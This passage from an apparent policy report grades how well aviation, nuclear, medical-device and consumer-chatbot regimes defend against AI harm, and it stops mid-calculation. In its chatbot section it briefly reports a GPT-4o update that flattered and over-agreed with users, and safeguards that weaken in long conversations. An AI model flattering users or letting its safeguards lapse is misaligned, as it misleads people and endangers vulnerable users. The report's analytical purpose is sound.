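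All three therefore stop short of the functions whose failure would bring down an aircraft. Companies are seeking approval for products with less critical functions. PilotEye, a camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean, uses machine learning to spot other aircraft and alert the pilot. AIN (2025) said in June 2025 that it was on its way to certification at Level C. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, quoted a prediction that Daedalean's detection system would probably be the first safety-critical machine-learning product in civil aviation.

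AI can also affect an aircraft without being on board. Engineers may use it to write code or prepare safety documents, and one finalist in a competition EASA held in September 2026 helps them work through certification requirements. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sensibly suggests that a tool may need no approval of its own if somebody independently checks everything it produces, but that it does need approval if people rely on its output unchecked. But reviewers tend to check less carefully once a tool is usually right. An error they missed would look like an ordinary design mistake, and investigators might never record it as AI harm.

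### Nuclear power plants

Nuclear regulators start from a similar principle, the single-failure criterion, which requires a reactor's safety systems to work even if any one component in them fails. Commonly, four separate channels measure the same quantity, such as the pressure in the reactor, and the reactor shuts down if any two indicate danger. A single faulty channel therefore can't prevent a necessary shutdown or cause a needless one.

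Redundancy of this kind protects against random breakdowns but not against common-cause failures. To guard against those, regulators want diversity, which means doing the same job by different methods. A plant could, for example, trigger a shutdown from temperature as well as pressure, or use equipment from two manufacturers. Britain's Sizewell B reactor, which started up in 1995, has a computerised protection system and a second one that uses magnetic logic and no software. British regulators would not credit the software with failing less often than about once in 10,000 demands, so the second system had to provide the rest of the required reliability.

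The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has taken a similar approach since the 1990s. An applicant who wants digital protection has to assume that a software defect disables all the copies at once and then analyse what happens to the plant. If the result is unacceptable, the plant needs another way to perform the function, and operators need displays and manual controls that the same defect can't disable. In 2023 the NRC allowed applicants to use risk estimates to justify other solutions, but it remained concerned about shared defects. Nuclear rules fit AI better than aviation's in one respect, because they require applicants to show that the plant can survive without the software, rather than prove that the software is free of defects.

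Plants do use AI, mostly for paperwork and maintenance. Diablo Canyon in California began installing a generative AI system in late 2024 to help staff search millions of pages of technical documents. Other American plants have used machine learning to sort reports of equipment problems, predict which parts will need repair and plan fuel loading. These systems can affect the reactor only through people, and none of them can move a control rod. They could still contribute to an accident if a search left out the relevant procedure or a model missed a failing pump. The plant would then depend on its conventional protection.

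Regulators have said fairly little about AI in control functions, and they have been cautious. In a joint paper in September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States noted that existing nuclear standards do not address AI's particular features. They advised designers to consider what happens when an AI component fails and to build the surrounding system so that the plant stays safe. The NRC's strategic plan for AI sets out a scale from systems that give people information to systems that operate without them. Companies that design very small reactors have an interest in the more autonomous systems, since a full control-room crew is expensive for a reactor with little output.

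The nuclear regime is changing. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026. Under the same order, the NRC must reconsider the model behind its radiation limits, which assumes that any dose carries some risk. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the NRC's five commissioners, Christopher Hanson. A separate order set up a programme to get at least three test reactors running by July 2026 under Department of Energy authority, outside the NRC's normal licensing.

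Supporters argue that the old process was so slow and expensive that it prevented new plants without making existing ones safer, and a deadline does not by itself lower a standard. The change in who reviews is more worrying, because Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and the Department of Energy promotes nuclear power today. These changes don't give AI control of a reactor, but a grade based on the NRC's reputation before 2025 may be too high by the time anyone applies to use AI for control.

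### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a separate domain with much less outside control. The best evidence about automation there comes from two false alarms, neither of which involved AI.

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack. A training scenario had got into the live warning system. The military alerted bomber crews and launched fighters, but within minutes officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system showed one American missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would not begin with so few missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the alarm.

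In 1979 the main protection was a second, independent source of information. In 1983 Petrov had no independent confirmation when he had to decide, so the protection was his judgement, and another officer might have passed the warning on. The two cases therefore support requiring a human to decide, but only where that human has time to doubt the machine and preferably something to check it against.

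The United States said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. Britain and France have made similar commitments. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a US defence law passed the next month made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action. Russia has made no comparable joint statement with the United States. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

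These commitments are political statements or national policy, which no treaty makes binding between countries and inspectors cannot verify. A promise that covers only the decision to launch leaves a government free to use AI for detecting missiles, ranking threats or drafting options, and a leader with ten minutes to decide may have little other information. The American wording of 2022 is better because it also covers informing the decision, though it depends on what officials consider "critical".

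### Do complex systems fail whatever the safeguards?

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He had studied the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, where several small faults combined in a way the operators could not understand at the time.

Perrow's argument depends on two properties. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee, so small failures can combine into one that nobody planned for. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly and with little slack, so people have no time to work out what is happening. Perrow thought that a system with both properties needs contradictory kinds of management, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and drilled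 responses. Extra safeguards may not help, because each one adds parts and connections that can interact. He placed nuclear plants and nuclear weapons firmly in this group.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied air traffic control, aircraft carriers and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which seemed to contradict Perrow. They found that such "high-reliability organisations", as they are known in the literature, can combine the two kinds of management he thought incompatible. A carrier's crew follows a strict hierarchy in routine work, but in an emergency authority moves to whoever knows most, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. People in these organisations report their own mistakes without expecting punishment, and train constantly for rare events.

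Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the record to favour the high-reliability view, since no weapon had ever gone off by accident. He found a long series of close calls, including some that the safeguards had helped cause, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained more. High-reliability researchers can answer that none of the close calls ended in a nuclear explosion. A weakness of the debate is that both sides can explain the same record. Perrow did not say how often normal accidents should happen, and the Berkeley group mostly chose to study organisations that were already doing well.

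Aviation's long-term record supports the high-reliability side. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death on a commercial flight fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Aircraft became far more complex over the same period, so the fall would be hard to explain if complexity made a high accident rate unavoidable.

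The 737 MAX crashes fit Perrow's theory poorly. He distinguished normal accidents from those in which one component fails with foreseeable consequences. The crashes were close to the second kind, because a sensor sent a false reading to a program that could move the tail, and an engineer who asked what would happen if the sensor failed could have found the answer. Better organisation could have prevented both crashes. Learned AI may bring systems closer to the kind Perrow had in mind, since nobody can list in advance all the ways a network might respond. That would be a reason to expect some failures even under good regulation, but there is almost no record so far to test it on.

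### How little authority learned AI has, and the grades

In civil aviation, regulators and standards bodies have kept machine learning out of Levels A and B, and the examples above advise or alert a pilot. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with the normal process only up to Level C, and only for selected applications. ACAS X itself uses a table that engineers computed in advance and can inspect entry by entry, although the FAA's roadmap credits machine learning with the risk models behind it. In nuclear plants, AI helps staff with documents, maintenance and planning, while conventional equipment shuts down the reactor. Secrecy makes the role of AI in nuclear weapons less certain, but the governments that have spoken say that people make the decisions.

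So civil aviation and civil nuclear power use almost no learned AI in safety-critical control. That alone would explain why it has caused no crash or meltdown, and it leaves the other defences untested.

The table grades the regimes as they apply to an AI system whose maker wants to use it for a safety-critical function.

| Question | Aviation | Civil nuclear power (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety before use? | Strong. No certificate without it, and no accepted route yet for learned components at the top two levels. | Strong. An operator needs a licence, and approval for major changes to protection systems. |
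| Explicit failure target? | Strong. One in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic condition, though testing cannot show that a network meets it. | Strong for the plant: the NRC's benchmark is one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. No equivalent for AI. |
| Independent review? | Mixed. The regulator is competent, but makers' own employees do much of the approving. | Strong until 2025, now less certain because of political pressure and the route through the Department of Energy. |
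| Mandatory reporting? | Strong. Duties for accidents and serious incidents, plus confidential reports of near misses. | Strong. Plants must report specified events, including many that harmed nobody. |
| Independent investigation? | Strong. A separate agency investigates. | Mixed. The NRC usually investigates plants that it has itself licensed. |
| Power to stop use? | Strong in law, but the FAA used it late in 2019. | Strong. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant after finding operators asleep on duty. |

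Aviation and nuclear power both meet the definition of a mature safety regime, though independent review is the weakest point in aviation and increasingly doubtful in American nuclear power. Nuclear weapons would get much lower grades because the armed forces that operate the systems also review them, investigate their failures and decide what the public learns. The 1979 and 1983 alarms show that strict internal procedures exist, but an outsider can't grade them with any confidence. Forecasters who list "nuclear" as a well-defended domain should therefore say whether they mean reactors or weapons.

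## Grading the defences for medical devices

Regulators have kept learned AI out of the functions that keep an aircraft flying or shut down a reactor, but they have allowed far more of it in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,600 medical devices that use AI, including some that guide surgeons during operations. Medical devices are therefore a better test of the claim than aviation or nuclear power, because they are regulated fairly strictly and many of them use machine learning.

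### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers low-risk products such as elastic bandages, most of which need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, and Class III covers devices such as pacemakers, whose failure could kill or seriously injure someone. Makers in every class must follow the FDA's quality rules and report adverse events. The evidence they must provide before selling a device depends on the regulatory route they take.

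The table follows the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The counts come from *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), in which Lin, Jain and colleagues reviewed FDA records on the 691 AI devices authorised by July 2023.

| Route | Typical device | What the maker must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
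| 510(k) | Moderate risk, similar to a device already on sale | "Substantial equivalence" to that earlier device, called the predicate | 668 (96.7%) |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no similar earlier device | That the device itself is safe and effective | 20 (2.9%) |
| Premarket approval | High risk | That the device is safe and effective, with clinical evidence | 3 (0.4%) |

The FDA uses "premarket approval" only for the strictest route. It calls a 510(k) device "cleared", and "authorised" covers all three.

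The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), and about three-quarters are for radiology. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the previous year's total as 1,451 and reports that no device on the list uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Most listed devices came through the 510(k) pathway, as the Congressional Research Service confirmed in June 2026.

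Equivalence saves pointless work. A company that makes a slightly different X-ray machine should not have to prove again that X-rays are useful. But a predicate can have its own predicate, in a chain going back decades. If each device differs a little from the one before, the newest can be quite unlike the oldest, and possibly nobody has tested any of them rigorously on patients. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research showing that about a third of the AI devices cleared this way descend from devices without AI.

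The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, is an early example of what a comparison with older models can miss. It reached the American market in the 1980s as equivalent to earlier accelerators. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had hardware locks that prevented the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration. The company left those locks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. If an operator corrected a typing mistake quickly enough, the software could miss the correction and fire a beam far too strong for the patient. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine is known to have given six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died.

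The Therac-20 turned out to have the same software fault, but there it had only blown fuses because the hardware locks stopped the beam. The company at first told hospitals that an overdose was impossible, and a hospital physicist in Texas worked out how to reproduce the fault. The case involved no learned AI, but it is still the clearest example in medicine of designers removing an independent safeguard because they trusted the software.

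### Devices that change

The FDA reviews a device as it is on one date, and a significant change normally requires a new submission. This suits a hip implant better than an AI model, which the maker may want to retrain every few months.

Since 2022, US law has allowed makers to include a "predetermined change control plan" in the original submission, setting out which changes they intend to make and how they will assess them. For example, the maker of a program that flags bleeding in brain scans could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and name the test it must pass before release. If the FDA accepts the plan and the device stays safe and effective, the maker can release that change without another review. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025.

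This is more permissive than aviation, where the first standard for machine learning will cover only frozen models. It seems a sensible compromise, since a ban on retraining would leave hospitals with models known to be out of date. However, a plan covers only changes the maker chooses to make. A model can also perform worse because the patients change, for instance when a hospital starts using it on a group that was rare in the training data.

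### Where the FDA's oversight stops

Much of the AI in hospitals is not legally a device at all. In 2016 Congress excluded software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional.
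- The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA interpreted these conditions fairly strictly in 2022. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had added requirements with no basis in the law, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts. The FDA relaxed its position in January 2026. Its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is dated 29 January and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier.

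The main change is that the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Such software still counts as a device. In the guidance's examples, a program can estimate a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test without FDA oversight. The FDA will oversee a program that predicts trouble within the next 24 hours, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to check the reasoning. Software can also propose a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings without oversight, but the FDA will oversee it if it works from the image itself.

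So the boundary depends mostly on the type of data and the urgency of the decision, which are only rough guides to danger. Software that recommends a specific antibiotic, for example, can escape oversight even though the wrong antibiotic can kill a patient with a serious infection.

The last of the four conditions treats the doctor as a safeguard, but a doctor who relies too much on the software is not an independent one. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a set of slides for a seminar in March, acknowledges "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, and adds that it gets worse under time pressure. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient-safety non-profit ECRI, made a similar point about X-rays in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). A hospital can require a clinician to look at every image,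 but it can't tell from a brief glance how often its clinicians catch a serious error.

Software near this boundary can perform badly for a long time. Hospitals adopted a sepsis prediction model that Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sold without FDA clearance. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 outside evaluation by Wong and colleagues, which found that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. The FDA now lists sepsis alarms among the functions it oversees.

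Software that gives medical recommendations to patients is a device, but consumer products for "general wellness" can avoid the device rules. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) revised this policy on 6 January 2026. Wearables that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen levels without piercing the skin can now qualify if the readings are only for wellness and do not replace an authorised device, according to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026). Six months earlier, the FDA had sent the wearables company WHOOP a warning letter about its blood pressure feature, and Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech* describes the new policy as a step back from that letter. A person with high blood pressure may well trust a reassuring reading from a wristband even if it is labelled as a wellness product. General chatbots are also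 usually outside the device rules, because their makers don't market them for a medical purpose, even though many people use them for one.

The FDA issued both January documents without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The changes also affect injury reporting, because if the FDA does not enforce the device rules for a product, it does not enforce the duty to report injuries either. Official counts of harm from medical AI will therefore leave out some of the software with the weakest defences.

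### How much makers prove before release

Clearance shows that a device resembles an earlier one and performs acceptably in tests, often on stored images, but rarely that patients do better. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, starting from the trial registrations linked in the FDA's summaries. They found registered trials for 34 devices (2.5%). For 28 of these, the trials mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for health. Only three devices (0.2%) had a trial that mainly measured something that directly affects patients, such as death, serious illness or ability to function.

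A program's accuracy can be a poor guide to patients' outcomes. A program that finds more small tumours may save lives through earlier treatment, but it may also lead to surgery for tumours that would never have hurt the patient. Accuracy tests do not distinguish between these two effects.

The figure of three is probably too low. The search missed trials that companies had not registered and studies they had kept confidential, and some of the FDA's summaries were inaccessible. The team also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the gap may reflect device regulation in general. Many of these products, such as software that removes noise from a scan, don't need a trial that measures survival.

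Lin and colleagues nevertheless reached a similar result from different material. They read the summaries in which the FDA explains its decisions and found patient outcomes for three of 691 devices and randomised trials for six. Only 28% of the devices had safety assessment results in their summaries. The share was 37% for devices cleared before 2021 and 13% for those cleared later. The summaries are public and leave out confidential material, so the FDA may have seen evidence that a hospital deciding whether to buy a device has not.

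This evidence is weaker support for a forecast about harm than it first appears, because a device with no outcome trial may be safe. The studies show that nobody outside the company and the FDA can tell whether such a device is safe, and that the regime depends heavily on noticing problems after release.

### What recalls measure

A recall can mean removing a device from use, but often it means correcting it in place, for example with a software update. Makers start nearly all recalls themselves. The FDA can order one if a maker refuses and the device endangers health, though it rarely has to, according to Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*.

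Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. They also found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the figure for 510(k) devices in general. Part of that difference may be because many AI devices are new. A device cleared in 2023 cannot yet have had a recall in its fifth year, so early recalls make up more of the total.

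Better testing might prevent some recalls. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024, 43 of which had recalls. The recall rate was 7.8% among devices without a clinical study and 2.6% among those with one, but the gap shrank a great deal once they accounted for other device features. For a typical radiology product, their model put the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a study (uncertainty range 1.6–16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2–12.7%), and the ranges overlapped almost completely.

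The second analysis may understate the benefit of testing because Ren and colleagues adjusted for the problems that users had reported with each device. If poor testing leads to more problems, and those problems lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of testing's effect. Clinical testing probably helps, but neither study shows by how much, and makers who test their products well may also be more careful in other ways.

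A larger difficulty is that many recalls have nothing to do with AI. In Ren and colleagues' data, 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware had a recall, against 2.1% of software-only products. Lin and colleagues' list includes recalls for low battery life, a probe handle that might crack, and lubricating grease that showed up on head scans. Chen and colleagues attribute 46% of AI-device recalls to software, compared with 9% for 510(k) devices generally. But that 46% includes ordinary programming mistakes, which the records don't separate from errors by a trained model.

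Recalls are also evidence that a defence worked, since somebody noticed a fault and had to act on it. A domain with no recall system would have fewer faults on record. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and suggested that investors push them to launch too early. Another explanation is that these companies sell more units, so more people have the chance to discover a fault.

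### What MAUDE misses

The FDA keeps adverse event reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days, or within five if urgent action is necessary. They must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody but would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if they happened again. Hospitals now have reporting duties too, which they did not have at the time of the Therac-25. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

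On paper this is a strong system, and the rule on malfunctions should produce a record of near misses, which many other domains lack. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the system works for AI. The paper linked 823 cleared devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, of which 857 were for malfunctions, 84 for injuries and two for deaths. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of the reports.

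The reports were often too incomplete to explain what had happened. None gave the place of the event, 32% gave no date, and 73% did not specify whether the person reporting was a health professional. Some of the classifications were misleading. Both deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, but neither report indicated that the monitor had played a part. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The company traced the mistake to one of its human analysts, but the database records an injury associated with an AI device.

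Many errors by AI devices would never be reported, because they are visible only across many patients. Suppose a program gives 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. The program is badly wrong, but no single patient's result is clearly a malfunction, since an 80% chance leaves a 20% chance of being healthy. The same is true of a model that slowly gets worse as its patients change, or that works less well for one ethnic group. Doctors who find a program useless may ignore it, and they have no reason to report that.

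The number of reports can make a device look safer or more dangerous than it is, because a careful company may file more reports than a careless one and nobody knows how often each device is used. Babic and colleagues recommend that makers provide quarterly updates on how their models are performing and where hospitals are using them. They also want serious injuries and deaths to be independently investigated before a report is filed. The FDA has begun to look for a better method than waiting for reports. Schabacker said in November 2026 that the agency had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time, but he gave no timetable.

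### The TruDi sinus-surgery reports

The best-known recent case shows how little these records can establish. TruDi is a navigation system that displays the position of surgeons' instruments inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021. In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* described what followed.

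In the three years or so that TruDi was on the market before the change, the FDA received eight reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since the change, the FDA has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. They describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025, and most allege that the system misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, and both are suing. One lawsuit alleges that the product was "arguably safer" before the company added AI.

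Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" connecting the system or its AI to the injuries. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits.

Reports rose to roughly nine times as many a year as before, but Reuters does not say how many operations used TruDi in each period. If surgeons used it nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation did not change. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt people to report, and the FDA sometimes gets several reports about one event. The company may have changed other parts of the product at the same time. Both strokes followed operations by the same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, so they are not two independent tests of the software.

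It is also unclear which part of the system failed, if any did. Acclarent said the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest path between two points. Most of the reported errors concern the location of instruments, which a navigation system must track with or without AI. An error in recognising anatomy could make an instrument appear to be in the wrong place, but so could a badly calibrated sensor.

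Neither Integra's denial nor the rise in reports shows whether TruDi caused the injuries. Integra is right that an adverse event report does not establish a cause, and the FDA says the same. But because these reports do not establish causes, the lack of proof in them is not evidence that the device is safe. Integra also has an interest in the answer, and a court's protective order covers some of the material that might help. An investigator would need the system's logs from each operation, the number of operations with each version of the software, and the usual rate of such injuries in sinus surgery without TruDi. An official body would collect the equivalent after an airliner crash, but no agency routinely does so for a medical device. Unless a court or the FDA makes a finding, TruDi will remain a case of alleged causation.

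Other cases in the Reuters investigation have the same weakness. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors with AI had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one. That may be correct, but the company was investigating itself and declined to explain each incident fully. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports on listed AI devices between 2021 and October 2025, and at least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming, but neither figure is a count of harm by AI.

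### The grades

A grade for this regime has to consider whether the FDA has enough reviewers. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep up. A unit that tested AI devices, partly by trying to make them fail, lost about 15 of its 40 specialists in the early 2025 staff cuts. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. A health department spokesman replied that the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting. That does not answer the scientists' concern, because reviewers can apply the same standards to every product and still have too little time for each.

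The table grades authorised AI devices separately from the decision-support and wellness software that the FDA leaves alone.

| Question | Authorised AI devices | Software the FDA leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety before use? | Mixed. The FDA must usually clear the device, but mostly on its likeness to an earlier one. | None required by the FDA. |
| Explicit failure target? | Weak. Reviewers look at accuracy, but no general limit on dangerous failures exists. | None. |
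| Independent review? | Mixed. FDA staff or accredited outside reviewers check the evidence, with fewer AI specialists than in 2024. | None, unless a hospital does its own. |
| Mandatory reporting? | Strong as a duty, including for dangerous malfunctions. The reports are often incomplete and miss gradual errors. | Not enforced. |
| Independent investigation? | Weak. The maker usually investigates its own device. | Nobody has the task. |
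| Power to stop use? | Strong. The FDA can order a recall, and makers usually act before it has to. | Limited. The FDA can bring a product back under the device rules. |

Medical devices therefore only partly meet the definition of a mature safety regime. They have mandatory reporting and a real power to stop use, but there is little proof of safety for most AI products and no equivalent of the agencies that investigate air crashes. A forecaster who lists them beside aviation as a well-defended domain overrates them, unless the device is one of the few that went through premarket approval. The same hospital may use a TruDi system and a program that suggests antibiotics, though their defences differ as much as those of two separate domains.

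## Grading the defences around consumer chatbots and agents

General chatbots are usually outside the FDA's device rules, but consumer AI has other defences. Companies have their own safeguards, New York and California have laws on companion chatbots, and the European Union's AI Act covers chatbots, as do general consumer protection and liability laws. But most of the rules written for chatbots are new, and the older general laws mostly work after somebody has been harmed.

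### From training to release

A company makes a chatbot by training a language model on a large amount of text and then on examples and ratings of good answers. The second stage largely determines how the chatbot responds when, for example, a user mentions suicide. The company then tests the model, partly by having people try to provoke bad answers, and decides whether to release it.

In the United States, no official has to approve that decision. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But the law is about catastrophes, meaning single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Since August 2025, the EU has required makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Neither law requires proof that a particular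 chatbot is safe for a user in distress.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, illustrates the limits of company testing. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. Some of the company's expert testers had felt that something was off, but other tests looked good and early users liked the model, so OpenAI released it, then withdrew it within days. An outside reviewer with the power to block the release might have done so, though few regulators would have withdrawn the update so quickly.

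Once a chatbot is public, the company adds more defences. Usage rules forbid some purposes, such as planning violence. Filters scan for dangerous requests, the chatbot refers users who seem suicidal to a crisis line, and staff can review worrying conversations and ban accounts. Nearly all of these measures began as company policy.

Chatbot companies were late to check users' ages. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 and require a parent's permission for users under 18, but for years the company mostly took users' word for their age. It added parental controls in September 2025 and started estimating ages from how people use ChatGPT in January 2026. Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. From January 2027, a California law will require app stores and operating system makers to pass users' age ranges to apps.

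These layers can fail together because the same model has to refuse a dangerous request, suggest a crisis line and question a false belief. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, because the effects of the model's safety training may weaken as the exchange grows. A long conversation can therefore defeat all three defences at once, and people who depend heavily on a chatbot are likely to have the longest conversations. A separate program that monitors the conversation, or a member of staff who reads it, is less likely to fail along with the model.

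### What the law requires

The main legal defences began at different times.

| Defence | In force since | Main requirement | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer-protection laws | Long before chatbots | No unfair or deceptive practices, such as false claims of safety | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | 2 February 2025 | No manipulation, or exploitation of vulnerable people, that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Mainly national authorities |
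| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | Detect suicidal users and refer them to help; remind all users that they are not talking to a human | State attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | A suicide-prevention protocol, with extra protection for minors | Anyone whom a violation injures, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| EU AI Act, transparency | 2 August 2026 | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | Mainly national authorities |

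SB 243 applies to "companion chatbots", AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. To run one, an operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm that includes referring suicidal users to a crisis service, and it must publish that protocol. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable steps against sexual content and, by default, remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators will report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

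The California law excludes customer-service bots and some productivity tools, among others. It is less clear how far it covers a general assistant that some people treat as a friend. A November 2026 suit, EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), may help to settle this, since one of its claims uses the law. Lawyers for a 13-year-old girl allege that Google's Gemini, which she came across through search on a school laptop, diagnosed her with severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress.

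Under New York's law, chatbots must remind both adults and children that they are talking to software, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. These reminders mainly help people who have lost track of this, but a person can depend on a chatbot while knowing it is software. The crisis protocols are probably more useful, but neither state has to approve them before a chatbot goes on sale, and neither limits how many suicidal users they may miss.

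The federal government has mostly gathered information. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test chatbots that act as companions and how they limit harm to children. The companies must answer, but the FTC would have to bring a case to make them change their products. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expected the inquiry to keep pressure on the industry.

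Members of Congress from both parties have proposed stricter rules, such as the GUARD Act of October 2025, which would ban companion chatbots for minors. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (March 2026) suggested that the growing number of lawsuits might push Congress to pass federal safety standards. Meanwhile, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a national law that would override many state rules, but told officials not to propose overriding those on child safety.

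States have also used their general powers to sue OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. These suits could change ChatGPT without any new law, but they may take years.

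### Liability as a defence

People injured by a product, or their families, can sue the company that made it. The threat of a lawsuit can prevent harm because a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to fix the product first. This threat does not depend on a regulator having foreseen the danger, which is useful for a technology that changes as fast as chatbots.

How well this works depends on how often companies actually have to pay, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and would prevent 20 deaths, each of which would cost the company $10 million in damages. If the company had to pay for every death, the safeguard would save it

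20 × $10 million = $200 million

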